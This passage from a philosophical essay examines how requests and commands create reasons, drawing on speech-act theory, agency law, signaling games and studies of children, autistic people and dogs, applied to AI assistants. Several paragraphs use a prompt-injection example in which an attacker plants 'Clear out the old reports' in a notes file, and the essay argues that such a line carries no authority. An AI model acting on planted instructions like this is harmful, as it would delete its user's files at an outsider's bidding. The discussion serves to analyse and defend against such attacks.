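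Lepore and Stone also address cases that no convention seems to cover. They deny that many metaphors, insinuations and hints are communicative acts with a definite content. In their view, a speaker who insinuates something only sets off an open-ended train of thought in the hearer. So a user who types "The old reports are still here" may have hinted at something without giving an instruction. A designer might welcome this, because an assistant has more reason to check with the user before deleting files when it has only a hint than when it has an instruction.

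Lepore and Stone's theory doesn't fully answer the objection. They accept that a listener must still work out which reading the speaker is using, and this is a question about the speaker. Their theory narrows this question, because the listener considers only a few readings that the grammar and the previous sentence make available, rather than everything a person might want.

### What authority adds

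Even a complete theory of requests would not explain why the manager's email obliges anyone to do anything. In "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons" (1982), Hart approached this question by asking what a person who gives a command is trying to achieve. He openly borrowed the structure of his answer from Grice and said that the commander intends the hearer to act at least partly because the hearer recognizes what the commander wants. He then described the special kind of reason the commander has in mind.

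An instruction is meant to be *peremptory*, so that the hearer acts on it instead of weighing up whether to act. It is also meant to be *content-independent*, so that it gives the hearer a reason to act whatever the task is. A manager might tell someone to delete files, water the plants and book a room. These tasks have nothing in common, but she intends her say-so to be a reason to do each one. Advice is different, because its value depends on what the adviser recommends.

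A stranger in the street could have all these intentions and still give nobody a reason to obey. According to Hart, authority also requires that people generally treat the commander's directives as peremptory and content-independent reasons, as judges treat the acts of a legislature. He therefore defines a command by the commander's intentions but explains authority by a social practice. This gives rules and penalties a separate place in Hart's account, whereas Strawson had found it a strain to fit them into his own account of orders.

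Joseph Raz called such a reason pre-emptive because it has to replace the reasons the authority was supposed to weigh, rather than be added to them. Suppose two neighbors ask an arbitrator to settle a quarrel about where a fence should go. The arbitrator considers the cost, the light and the old boundary line, and makes a decision. If the neighbors then weighed that decision alongside their own considerations, they would count the same considerations twice and the arbitration would be pointless.

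In "Authority, Law, and Morality" (1985), Raz derived two requirements from this role. A directive must be, or at least be presented as, somebody's view of how its subjects should behave. Its subjects must also be able to identify it without reopening the questions it was meant to settle. Neighbors who had to decide where the fence should go before they could tell what the arbitrator had ruled would have no use for the ruling. The second requirement favors public marks of authority, such as a signature or a seal. The first still involves a mind, because frost that happened to spell out "Move the fence" would not be anybody's view.

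Raz's test of whether an authority is legitimate is hard for a machine to apply. As *How Requests Create Reasons* summarizes it, a command creates a duty when, and because, obeying it makes the addressee more responsive to reasons that already apply. An assistant would need to know what good reasons there are, which requires a deep understanding of human values. A designer can avoid this by telling the assistant whose instructions to follow, as AI developers do in their written rules. The assistant then recognizes a role, and people remain responsible for whether that role deserves obedience.

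In *Giving Practical Reasons*, Enoch (2011) compares three cases to help explain how one person can create a reason for another just by speaking. Someone who points out smoke on the stairs shows people a reason to leave that was already there. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives customers a reason to buy less, but only because they already had reason not to overspend. Enoch calls this *triggering* a reason. A review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the new price as one premise and an older rule, such as keeping enough money for the rent, as the other. Finally, a friend who asks you to read a draft seems to create a reason from nothing, which Enoch calls *robust* reason-giving.

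Enoch argues that the friend is doing a special kind of triggering. You already had reason to do your friend a favor if asked, and the friend has now asked. Unlike the grocer, the friend intends to give you a reason, communicates this intention, intends you to recognize it, and intends the reason to depend in the right way on your recognizing it. *How Requests Create Reasons* retells a case of Enoch's where this last condition fails. Someone asks for your help, and you agree because you know that an onlooker will admire you. The request has given you a reason, but the reason depends on the onlooker.

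Critics reply that a threat can pass the same test. A mugger who says "Hand over your wallet" also communicates an intention to give the victim a reason, and the victim's reason depends on recognizing that intention. If so, the intentions don't distinguish the friend from the mugger, and the difference lies in which existing reason each of them triggers. For an assistant, that reason would be the standing requirement to do what its principal asks. The planted line in the notes file doesn't trigger that requirement, however clearly the attacker intends it to.

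In a 1989 article, Andreas Dorschel asked what a hearer has to grasp to understand a directive. He held that this includes recognizing the speaker's claim to authority. A common answer is that the hearer must know what would count as carrying out the directive, and Agent Communications Vault's *What is it to Understand a Directive Speech Act?* reports that Dorschel thought this answer defective. For example, a subordinate's reports have to be gone by Friday whether she is to obey her manager's order, take a friend's advice or grant a colleague's request. If she knew only this, she would not know whether she was free to refuse.

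Recognizing the claim doesn't require accepting it. The second castaway objected because he understood that he had been given an order. The speaker doesn't have to believe the claim either. An impostor who writes "As head of records, I direct you to delete these files" claims authority that she knows she lacks. An assistant could detect the claim in her words and signature, and could reject it by consulting a staff list, without forming any view of what she believes.

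### A manager whose orders become requests

Kukla (2014) argues in *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* that some speakers fail to give an order even though they have the authority and follow the convention. If convention and authority make an order, these speakers should succeed. In Kukla's example, Celia manages a factory floor where most of the workers are men. Her job entitles and requires her to give them orders, and she uses the words that managers normally use. According to Townsend's *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities*, the workers aren't used to taking orders from a woman there, so they respond as if she had made requests. They often don't do what she says, and they offer no excuse. When they do comply, they resent her for not being grateful.

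The resentment is telling because people owe thanks for a favor, not for obedience. An order from a proper authority also creates an obligation, while a request gives a reason that is in some sense discretionary, as *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* puts it. Kukla concludes that the workers' response makes Celia's utterances actual requests.

This rests on a general view that a speech act gets its force from the difference it makes in practice. In Townsend's example, if he renames a potted plant Greg and everyone goes on calling it Jermaine, something has gone wrong with the renaming. Kukla uses "uptake" for this whole pattern of response, which is much broader than the hearer's understanding. *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (Langton 2015) discusses the opposite case, in which a master orders a slave to do something and what is permissible shifts to fit the master's words.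 David Lewis called this adjustment accommodation, and Celia's workers withhold it from her.

Townsend finds the same pattern at Uluṟu, the sandstone monolith in central Australia. Australian law has recognized the Aṉangu community as its owners since 1985, and Aṉangu law forbids visitors to climb it. An elder wrote in a 2004 visitor guide, "You shouldn't climb it!" But Parks Australia, the government agency that managed the park jointly with the community, maintained the handrails and announced on a sign that the climb was open. Tour companies presented climbing as a personal choice. Townsend argues that until the route closed in 2019, the people who mattered most treated the Aṉangu's order as a gentle request to respect the local culture.

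An intentionalist can describe both cases without saying that uptake can override a speaker's intention. On this view, as Harris and colleagues explain, a speaker performs a communicative act just by making an utterance with the right intention. To communicate successfully, the speaker also needs the hearer to recognize that intention, and getting the hearer to respond as intended is a further success. If the workers don't realize that Celia is giving orders, she has still given them orders but has failed to communicate them. If they realize it and don't care, she has communicated successfully and they have disobeyed.

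This description accounts better for blame. If Celia has only made requests, the workers who ignored her were free to refuse, and it is hard to see how her employer could discipline them. The natural complaint on her behalf is that she gave an order and they treated it as something less. A defender of Kukla can answer that an order nobody treats as binding is a poor sort of order, and that calling it one hides how little power Celia has. Both sides can agree that she lacks the practical power her position should bring, but they disagree about whether that power is part of the force of her words.

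For an AI system, the intentionalist's answer is better, because a standard for following instructions has to be independent of the follower's own habits. Suppose an assistant treats every instruction from some group of users as an optional suggestion. If its response determined whether they had given instructions or suggestions, it would have understood them correctly, and nobody could criticize it for failing to follow instructions. Kukla's view concerns the practices of a whole community, so one assistant's mistake would not change much. But when copies of the same model make up most of an audience, their shared habits could come close to being the community's practice.

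### The reasonable agent

Lawyers have had to settle disputes about instructions without a theory of meaning, and their approach falls between the two camps. In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and is subject to that person's control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of American agency law, the relationship begins when both parties show that they agree to it. An agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, based on the principal's "manifestations," which include words and conduct, that the principal wishes her to do it.

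Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces section 2.02, on how far this authority extends. The authority covers whatever the principal's manifestations designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when she decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, she should follow that meaning. Otherwise, she should read them as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context, the circumstances she has notice of, and her duty of loyalty to the principal.

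This rule handles the user who types "archive" and means "erase." Under section 2.02, an assistant that knows about the mistake should follow the user's meaning, an assistant with no sign of the mistake should follow the ordinary meaning, and either would be acting within its authority. A strict conventionalist has no obvious reason to let the first assistant depart from the words. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the comparison with law is only an analogy, but the rule doesn't depend on who or what applies it.

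An agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but may not sell the principal's house. Someone hired to auction a collection of painted figurines may accept bids. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) quotes a comment that explains this authority on the grounds that a principal who wants something done will naturally also want certain incidental things. In the case it discusses, homeowners' roofers had opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that the roofers' authority to buy and install the shingles included authority to accept the terms, so the homeowners were bound by an arbitration clause.

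The result was different in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, which Open Casebook describes. A lawyer who handled a client's taxes and estate planning signed a hospital admission form that also contained an arbitration agreement. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. Both cases could be decided by knowing what people ordinarily hire roofers and tax lawyers to do, without discovering what the particular homeowner or patient had been thinking. An assistant could learn much about what people ordinarily hire others to do from records of past transactions.

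Authority can also end without any change in what the principal wanted. Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends an agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it. The instruction may still be clear, and the agent may know exactly what the principal wanted, but the agent no longer has a principal to act for.

Still, the "reasonable" standard requires a good deal of mind-reading. The agent has to form beliefs about the principal's wishes and objectives, which are facts about a mind even when the evidence for them is public. The imagined reasonable person, like any ordinary human being, also notices when a request makes no sense for the person making it. But the agent does not need to find intentions that the principal never showed. If Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books and secretly hopes that he will buy only red ones, Adam may buy a blue one. But if Adam knows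 that Paul says "first edition" when he means "first printing," Adam has no authority to buy a copy from the second printing, even though any bookseller would call it a first edition.

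## The view that instructions can be followed without attributing intentions

Functionalists hold that many human instructions work much like a hen's food call to her chicks. A chick that runs to the call does what the call is for, presumably without thinking about anyone's mind. In the functionalists' view, "Clear out the old reports" is an instruction because of what sentences of that form have done in the past, and people can follow it because they have learned a response that usually works. By contrast, an agent who asks what a reasonable person would take her principal to want has to think about somebody's mind.

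### Why imperatives persist

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, bases this view on proper functions. A thing's proper function is roughly the effect that explains why it keeps being copied. A thing may rarely perform its proper function. Most blinks at an approaching object keep nothing out of the eye, but the blink reflex has survived because a few kept something out. Similarly, an imperative that everybody ignores can still be an instruction.

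People copy words and grammatical patterns, though seldom whole sentences, and choose the ones that have the effects they want on hearers. Speakers keep using the imperative because hearers do what it describes often enough. Hearers keep complying because they benefit often enough, as when a child hears "Come and eat" and gets dinner. Each habit sustains the other, and neither requires speakers or hearers to think about each other's thoughts.

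This answers part of Grice's objection to conditioning theories. Onlookers may infer from a man's tail coat that he is going to a dance, but men don't wear tail coats because of that inference, so informing onlookers isn't the coat's function. To cover what a speaker means on a particular occasion, Millikan adds that the speaker's purpose can give the words a private function as well as their public one. The two functions can conflict, as when someone lies.

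An attacker who plants "Clear out the old reports" in a notes file exploits the public function of the imperative. A functionalist has to say that a well-trained assistant responds to more than the words, for example to whose message contains them, and that this doesn't require mind-reading either. The short story is harder because the character's line has the same origin as the user's, so the assistant would also need to have learned the signs that a text is fiction.

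Tying the imperative to compliance may be too simple. In *Sentences, utterances, and speech acts*, Kissine points out that "Yes, take it" can give permission, "Have a nice journey" expresses a wish, and "Hit me, and I'll hit you back" is a threat. He also cites a survey in which 122 of 552 languages wholly or partly lacked distinct imperative forms. Millikan can accept both points, since she thinks one grammatical pattern can have several functions. But then a hearer can't tell from the pattern alone which function an utterance has.

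### Describing and directing at once

Millikan assumes that evolution selected the hen's food call for a single effect, bringing the chicks to the food. That makes the call a directive. But it does its job only if there is food where the hen is, so it is also a description. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. The chick runs when it hears the call, without first forming a belief that there is food, consulting its desire to eat and concluding that it should run. The honeybee's dance, which shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there, probably works the same way.

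In her view, these signals are more primitive than pure orders or pure reports, because a creature must use inference to combine a bare fact with a goal, or a bare goal with facts, before it can use either. She finds the same double function in human speech. An officer who says "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" tells a soldier what will happen and also gives him the intention of doing it, with no decision in between. By Grice's standard, an order that worked only this way would be too similar to the grunt that makes a man blush, because the soldier would have nothing to decide.

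Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations both describe and direct, the core of Millikan's theory implies that all representations do. Her theory then couldn't distinguish instructions from statements of fact. An assistant has to distinguish them, or it might start deleting files when it reads that old reports are filling up the disk. Ward (2026) proposes a stricter test, on which a directive state must help a system reach an outcome under varying conditions and must not be tied to one particular behavior. "Clear out the old reports" could pass, because the assistant may have to delete some files, move others and ask for access to another folder to get the same result.

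### Learning a code from successes alone

David Lewis's signaling games, introduced in 1969, show how two parties could develop a code without knowing anything about each other's minds. Suppose a spotter on a building site can see whether a load has to go up or down. The crane operator can see the spotter but not the load. The spotter waves a red or a blue flag, neither of which means anything at first, and the operator then lifts or lowers the load. If the load goes the right way, both get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get 0.

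Suppose also that the two kinds of load are equally likely. If the spotter waves red for up and blue for down, and the operator lifts on red and lowers on blue, the expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Lewis called such a pair of strategies a signaling system, and the reverse code would work just as well. If the operator ignores the flags and always lifts, the expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The pair can get stuck there if the spotter always waves the same flag, because the operator then gains nothing by watching the flag and the spotter gains nothing by varying it.

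*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes a simple way to learn a code using urns. The spotter has one urn for each kind of load, containing a red ball and a blue ball. The operator has one urn for each flag, containing a "lift" ball and a "lower" ball. In each round, each of them draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back. They add another ball of the same kind to that urn only if the round succeeds.

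Suppose the load has to go up in the first round, the spotter draws red, and the operator draws "lift." The spotter's "up" urn now holds two red balls and one blue, and the operator's red urn holds two "lift" balls and one "lower." The next time a load has to go up, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, about 61 percent. The first success also gives blue an advantage as the signal for down, although nobody has used it yet. The operator will now lower the load one time in three on seeing red but one time in two on seeing blue, so the spotter's "down" urn will tend to gain more blue balls than red.

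Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that in this two-state game the process approaches perfect coordination in the long run. The operator keeps a tally of successes and does not need to consider what the spotter wants. Hu and colleagues note that the players may not even be aware that they are in a communication game. With more states, the same rule can lead to a flawed code in which one signal stands for two states. In one of their examples, the players achieve only 80 percent of the best possible payoff.

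Unequal odds also make the code harder to learn. If nine loads in ten have to go up, a signaling system still earns 1, but an operator who always lifts earns 0.9. Watching the flags now adds only 0.1, down from 0.5. Most early successes come from lifting, so "lift" balls pile up in both of the operator's urns. If each urn comes to hold nine "lift" balls and one "lower," then when a load has to go down, the operator will lower it only one time in ten, whichever flag the spotter waves. Such loads are also rare, so the pair has few successes from which to learn the signal for lowering.

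According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, evolving populations also frequently end up ignoring signals when some situations are more likely than others. Individuals who heed signals do badly when they meet others whose signals carry no information, because they give up the safer choice and gain nothing. Similarly, if an assistant is trained on success alone and "go ahead" is the right response to nearly every message, learning what "stop" means will barely improve its results.

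### When a signal counts as an order

In the basic game, the red flag is as much a report that the load has to go up as an instruction to lift it. Lewis suggested that the difference depends on who has to deliberate. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, added this to the game by letting each player choose whether to deliberate and rewarding them only when the right one did. A signal is imperative if the sender works out what to do and the receiver simply acts, and indicative if the sender passes on what it has seen and the receiver works out what to do. Vervet monkeys usually run up a tree at once when they hear the leopard alarm, so Huttegger suggests that it is imperative. The snake alarm makes them stand up and look around, so it may be indicative. By this test, "Clear out the old reports" is only partly an instruction, because the assistant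 has to work out which reports are old.

*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) describes an alternative by Kevin Zollman that doesn't mention deliberation. In Zollman's game, one sender signals to two receivers who have to do different things. For example, a restaurant manager might need Ana in the kitchen and Ben on the floor on banquet nights, and the reverse on other nights. If the manager tells them both "It's a banquet night," that settles what kind of night it is, but it settles what a listener should do only if you know who is listening. If the manager instead says "kitchen" to one and "floor" to the other, each word settles what to do, but someone who overheard it without knowing whom it was for couldn't tell what kind of night it was. Zollman counts a signal as imperative if it carries perfect information about the act but not about the state.

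Neither test refers to anyone's intentions. But both are tests for an observer who can see the whole game, and a receiver can play its part without knowing which kind of signal it has received. Chen's own game produced something closer to grammar. Some of his simulated learners settled on two-part messages in which one part marked whether the other was enough to act on, much as the imperative mood does in English. He acknowledges that the marker could also be read as another description of the world.

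### A reason to act

In his 2009 paper, Kissine applies a similar idea to ordinary conversation. He argues that an imperative presents some state of affairs as possible and desirable, whether or not the speaker desires it. It is also a directive if it gives the hearer a reason to bring that state of affairs about. His exact definition uses the common ground, everything that speaker and hearer mutually accept. An utterance directs the hearer to do something if, in at least one possible situation compatible with the common ground, the hearer would conclude that she should do it given the utterance, but would not conclude this without the utterance.

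"Get well soon" fails this test because a patient can't recover by deciding to. "Please be out," muttered by a child on her way to apologize to a neighbor, also fails. A user's instruction to "Clear out the old reports" passes, because the assistant is able to do it and had no reason to do it before. The assistant can work out what to do from the words and the background, without considering what the user intends it to recognize.

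However, the common ground still involves other minds, because Kissine defines mutual acceptance by the same endless layers of mutual knowledge that Schiffer used. A hearer who had to work through these layers would need at least as much mind-reading as Grice's account requires. She could instead rely on her own beliefs and assume that the speaker shares them. This would usually work, but it would fail with the user who wrongly believes that last night's backup succeeded.

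### Sentences nobody has used before

Functions come from history, but most sentences have no history because people constantly say things for the first time. Harris and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for functionalism. A competent assistant can follow the instruction "Move the purple invoices to the folder named after my dog", even though it may never have been given before.

Millikan can reply that the words and grammatical patterns do have histories, and that the function of the whole sentence follows from theirs. She uses the example of a chameleon to show how something new can have a function. A mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings. If the chameleon sits on a surface where no chameleon has sat before, its new coloring still has the function of hiding it.

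This reply works only for a learner that treats the parts of a signal separately. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, argues that standard urn learners don't. In his example, one signal indicates whether a professor will wear a dress or a suit, and another whether the clothes will be red or blue. The standard learner keeps a separate tally for each pair of signals, so if it forgets what one signal means, it also loses the information in the other. Freeborn designed two receivers that keep the partial information. One learns only from the individual signals, and the other also learns from their combinations. People in the experiments he cites can interpret combinations they have never seen. Following new sentences therefore seems to depend on the learner's design as well as its rewards, but neither of Freeborn's receivers represents the sender's mind.

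Composition helps less with words whose meaning depends on context. Harris and colleagues give the example of "tall," which can mean tall by the standards of the marathon runners in this race. "Old" might mean more than seven years old for tax records and more than a day old for weather reports, and a learner could pick up such standards from enough examples. It would have more trouble if the user had just mentioned that the auditors were coming on Friday and would want everything since March, because what counts as old would then depend on what the user is trying to achieve. A hint such as "The old reports are still here" is harder still, because it contains no directive words and people can use a sentence to hint at something that nobody has used it to hint at before.

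Many theorists therefore use functions to explain animal signals and perhaps some simple human exchanges, and intentions to explain the flexible cases. Millikan also combines the two approaches, since she explains hints by the speaker's purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later allowed that understanding may involve some inference even when it feels automatic.

A mixed theory has to explain how a hearer knows when the simple response isn't enough. She might learn signs of trouble, such as a folder name that matches no folder, and consider the speaker's intentions only when she notices one. This would save effort, but she would miss cases where the simple response isn't enough even though everything looks normal.

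### What happens to step 1

If functionalists are right about simple cases, step 1 of the argument about AI is false as a general claim. An assistant could recognize "Print this page" as an instruction and carry it out without attributing an intention to anyone. The hen's call may also count against the stronger reading of step 1, on which an utterance is an instruction only because somebody meant it that way. An intentionalist can answer that the call has a similar effect but isn't an instruction. Either way, an assistant that responded to simple instructions without attributing intentions wouldn't lose that ability just because its concept of intention had failed.

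It might still lose the ability for other reasons. Millikan observes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that devices sometimes have to work in conditions that aren't normal for them, and what they produce may then be unable to perform its function. Suppose the crane operator has had a thousand successful rounds, half of them with the red flag, so his red urn holds about 500 "lift" balls and perhaps one "lower." A new spotter arrives from a site where red means down. The operator will lower a load on red only about once in 500 tries, and he won't learn from his mistakes because failures remove no balls. A person who wondered what the new spotter meant could correct the problem after one mistake.

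Past success can also fail to show what an assistant has learned. Suppose that during training, there was a backup every time users told an assistant to delete files. "Delete what the user says" and "delete what the user says if there is a backup" would have earned the same rewards, so the training history doesn't determine which rule the assistant will follow when there is no backup.

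## What infants, autistic children and dogs do when told to do something

A toddler who brings her shoes when her father asks for them may have thought about what he wants, or she may have learned that the word "shoes," said in a certain tone, is a cue to fetch them. In everyday life both explanations predict the same behavior, so psychologists have to find or create situations in which they predict different behavior.

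Harris and colleagues treat the claim that communication requires advanced mind-reading as one that experiments could refute. Evidence that hearers with little theory of mind are good at following requests would count against the claim, while evidence that hearers can follow requests that require them to consider what the speaker knows or believes would support it.

Kissine points out that a hearer who used a long chain of Gricean reasoning to recognize "Could you pass the salt?" as a request would need beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Children don't master even beliefs about beliefs until they are about seven, yet they respond properly to such questions years earlier. This makes it doubtful that recognizing a request requires the long chain of reasoning, but a child could skip the chain and still have a simpler thought about the speaker's mind, such as "She wants the salt."

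### Doing something whenever somebody speaks

Two-year-olds are surprisingly good at responding to the intended meaning of an indirect request, not just its literal wording, according to *Children's comprehension of their mother's question-directives* (Shatz, 1978). In *On the development of communicative understandings* (1978), which reports two experiments, Shatz explained this apparent skill by suggesting that children follow a simple rule of doing something when somebody speaks to them. Adults often speak to toddlers to get them to act, so a child who follows this rule will often respond appropriately by luck. She will shut the door when she hears "Can you shut the door?" without distinguishing a request from a question. An assistant with the same habit would clear out the old reports whenever it read the sentence, even in the short story.

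If Shatz is right, toddlers should also act on sentences that aren't requests. Akhtar (1993), in *Sentence processing strategies of young children*, tested this by having a robot present sentences to 28 children at 18 months and again at 24 months. At both ages, the children tended to act when a sentence contained an action verb and to give information when its verb was a form of "to be." Akhtar concluded that children don't start out with a general bias to act, and that they are sensitive to signs of what a speaker is trying to communicate.

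The second conclusion goes further than the first. A child who has learned that action verbs call for action and that "is" calls for an answer would behave the same way without thinking about the speaker. Akhtar also found that mothers' use of yes/no questions to tell their children what to do predicted how the children responded. We would expect this if children pick up the habits of speech around them, whether or not they also think about intentions.

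### Autistic children and indirect requests

Many psychologists have held that autism involves difficulty with theory of mind, mainly because autistic people often do badly on false-belief tests. In a typical test, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. If hearers need theory of mind to recognize indirect requests, autistic children should follow such requests less often than plain imperatives.

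Kissine, De Brabanter and Leybaert (2012), in *Compliance with requests by children with autism*, looked for this difference in ordinary life. They filmed French-speaking autistic children in Belgium with adults they knew, and analyzed 525 requests. The abstract lists ten children, but the average of about 58 requests per child implies nine. The children were aged four to twelve, with non-verbal IQs from 36 to 73. They complied with 71 percent of imperatives such as "Pour the milk," 74 percent of questions such as "You close the jar?", 62 percent of statements, and 79 percent of fragments such as "Your place," meaning "Get back to your place." The differences between the four types were not statistically significant.

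The study had so few children that it could easily have missed a modest difference, and the statements did come out lowest. But it does show that these children didn't need an imperative to act. The researchers also argue that children with such low IQs were unlikely to be using a complicated alternative strategy to make up for a lack of mind-reading.

The study can't show whether the children distinguished requests from other remarks, because it counted only requests. A child who treated everything an adult said as a cue to do the most obvious thing at hand would have scored just as well. Kissine and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is close to Shatz's rule of thumb.

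They designed a second experiment to test it. In *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts* (Kissine, Cano-Chervel and colleagues, 2015), 15 autistic children aged 7 to 12 and 20 typically developing children, mostly three-year-olds, dressed a Mr. Potato Head toy with the help of an experimenter. The same sentence came up three times:

1. While the child was dressing the toy, the experimenter said "Oh! He has no hat!" as a prompt to add one.
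2. During work on a second toy, another adult, who was sitting at a desk with her back to them, said the sentence while looking at a magazine.
3. The first experimenter walked over, looked at the magazine and agreed, using the same sentence.

If the child had already put a hat on the toy, the experimenters used glasses instead. A child who understood the sentence in context would add the hat the first time and leave it alone the other two times.

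All 15 autistic children added the item when the experimenter prompted them, compared with 13 of the 20 younger children. In both groups, most of the children who had added the item didn't reach for it when the adults were discussing the magazine. The younger children made more mistakes when the comment came from the adult who had been playing with them. The autistic children were several years older and had larger vocabularies, so the comparison doesn't show that autism makes anyone better at the task.

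This result rules out the simplest explanation, that the word "hat" sets off a reach for a hat. But the child may still have learned to rely on the setting, and so to act on remarks an adult makes over the toy but not on remarks she makes over a magazine. An assistant can similarly use the position of a message to decide whether it contains instructions. Sensitivity to setting would be enough to keep an assistant from acting on the line in the short story, provided the setting was as easy to see as a magazine.

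Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024), in *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention*, criticize the experiment on two grounds. The person being addressed and the thing being talked about both changed between the request and the comments, so it is unclear which change the children noticed. A child also got full marks for the comments by doing nothing, which a child who wasn't listening would do too. Kissine and colleagues respond to a similar concern by saying that some of the autistic children looked at the speaker, and that even ignoring a remark from outside the game requires recognizing that it is outside.

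The experiment also didn't measure the children's theory of mind. Kissine and colleagues accept that the children may have had some understanding of the speaker's intentions, and that the two groups may have used different strategies. A diagnosis of autism is poor evidence that a particular child can't think about what someone wants, so the autistic children's success doesn't show that the task can be done without such thoughts.

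In a study by Marocchini and colleagues, which Frost and colleagues describe, autistic and non-autistic children aged 9 to 12 helped an experimenter recreate a drawing that she couldn't see. Sometimes she told them to describe something, and sometimes she only hinted, for example by saying "I don't remember the color of the grass." The autistic children scored lower on tests of theory of mind but responded to the requests as successfully as the others. The researchers suggested that a phrase like "the color of the grass" may have been enough to prompt the right answer. Every hint was a request, so the children never had to distinguish hints from similar remarks that weren't requests.

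### When the speaker's knowledge makes the difference

Frost and colleagues gave short stories to 26 autistic college students, 14 of them self-diagnosed, and 26 neurotypical students. The stories had two versions, meant to differ only in what the speaker knew. In one story, you are in a car with a friend who says "I'm cold." The remark is probably a complaint if the friend knows that the car's heater is broken, but probably a request to turn the heater on if the friend doesn't know. After each of eight stories, the students chose between two paraphrases of the remark, one as a comment and one as a request.

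| What the speaker knew | Paraphrase chosen | Autistic students | Neurotypical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the request would be pointless | Comment | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Nothing to make it pointless | Request | 86.5% | 82.7% |

The two groups did about equally well. The words of the final remark, the setting and the person addressed were the same in both versions, so the students must have used information about what the speaker knew. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that people can use another person's state of mind to decide whether an utterance is a request.

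It is weaker evidence about what they usually do. The stories stated what the speaker knew, so the students didn't have to work it out, and they could see from the choice of paraphrases that a request was one of the possibilities. In a real car, a driver might reach for the heater and then remember that it is broken.

The scores on other tests are also hard to interpret. Performance on a false-belief test didn't predict how well the students understood the remarks, but nearly everyone got top marks on it (the averages were 3.81 and 3.96 out of 4), so the scores varied too little to predict much. Students who were better at judging what people were feeling or thinking from photographs of their eyes chose the expected paraphrase more often. But that test requires choosing the right word for each expression, so a good vocabulary may have helped with both tasks.

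Research on children gives some support to a mixed theory, on which familiar requests need only a learned response and unusual ones need mind-reading. According to Frost and colleagues, children understand "Can you…?" requests by the age of two but begin to understand hints only at around four to six, roughly when they start to pass false-belief tests. Children's vocabulary and memory also improve over those years, however, so the timing doesn't show that one ability depends on the other. Also, 13 of the 20 younger children in the Potato Head experiment responded to "He has no hat!" although most were barely three. The hint may have been easy in that game, because the experimenter had already spent several minutes telling them what to put on the toy.

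### How dogs tell that a signal is for them

To notice an instruction, a dog first has to tell whether a person is addressing it. In *How dogs know when communication is intended for them* (2012), Kaminski, Schulz and Tomasello reported four studies in which a person pointed to or looked at one of two opaque cups. The researchers varied whether the person made eye contact with the dog, turned away or looked at someone else, and whether the person called the dog's name or another name. Whether dogs used the signal depended most on eye contact and less on hearing their own name. Puppies did about as well as adult dogs.

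The dogs' behavior in the experiments can be explained without the knowledge of a person's intentions that the title attributes to them. Eye contact could work as a switch that makes a dog attend to a person's gestures, either because evolution favored dogs that responded this way or because dogs learn that pointing is more often followed by food when the person is looking at them. The puppies did as well as the adults, so long experience seems unnecessary, but either the switch or a grasp of intentions could be inborn. To rule out the switch, an experimenter would need a case in which eye contact and the intention to communicate with the dog don't occur together, such as a person who looks at the dog while plainly pointing something out to somebody else.

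Even a mere switch would be useful, because it would stop a dog from responding to a gesture meant for another dog, just as an assistant must not act on a manager's email to a colleague.

### Working out what to fetch

Another dog learned to interpret instructions without any obvious need for mind-reading. In *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents* (2011), Pilley and Reid describe how a dog called Chaser learned the names of 1,022 objects over three years of intensive training. They also gave her random pairings of three commands (to take an object, touch it with her nose or touch it with her paw) and three names. She responded correctly to these combinations, which suggests that she had learned what each word contributed rather than a separate trick for each phrase. When she heard an unfamiliar name, she could pick out the one new object among familiar ones.

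Chaser only had to connect some sounds with objects and others with actions, then combine the two. She could also have chosen the new object for the new name by elimination, without considering why a speaker would use an unfamiliar word. The study wasn't designed to exclude this explanation, and because it tested only one dog, it doesn't show what most dogs can do.

The trainers knew the objects' names and locations. A speaker who is wrong about either is harder to interpret, because the hearer has to choose between what the speaker indicates and what the speaker has in mind. Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra tested 60 infants on this problem in *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication* (2010).

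An experimenter put two unfamiliar objects, a green watering can spout and a red lemon squeezer, in separate boxes and left the room. A second experimenter crept out from behind a curtain, swapped them and hid again. The first experimenter came back, pointed to one of the closed boxes and said there was a "sefo" in it. She then opened both boxes without looking inside and asked, "Can you get the sefo for me?"

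If the spout was originally in the box she pointed to, she would have thought it was still there. So by "sefo" she must have meant the spout, which was now in the other box. An infant who just followed her finger would give her the lemon squeezer. In a comparison condition, she came back in time to watch the second experimenter put the objects into their new boxes, so she had no false belief and the infant should choose the box she pointed to.

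Across three experiments, 28 of the 36 infants in the false-belief condition chose the box the experimenter didn't point to, and 20 of the 24 infants in the comparison condition chose the one she did. It made no difference whether she used the new word "sefo" or only "it." A coder who watched 12 clips of her pointing couldn't tell better than chance whether she had seen the swap, so her manner probably didn't reveal the answer to the infants. Some infants tried to tell her about the person behind the curtain.

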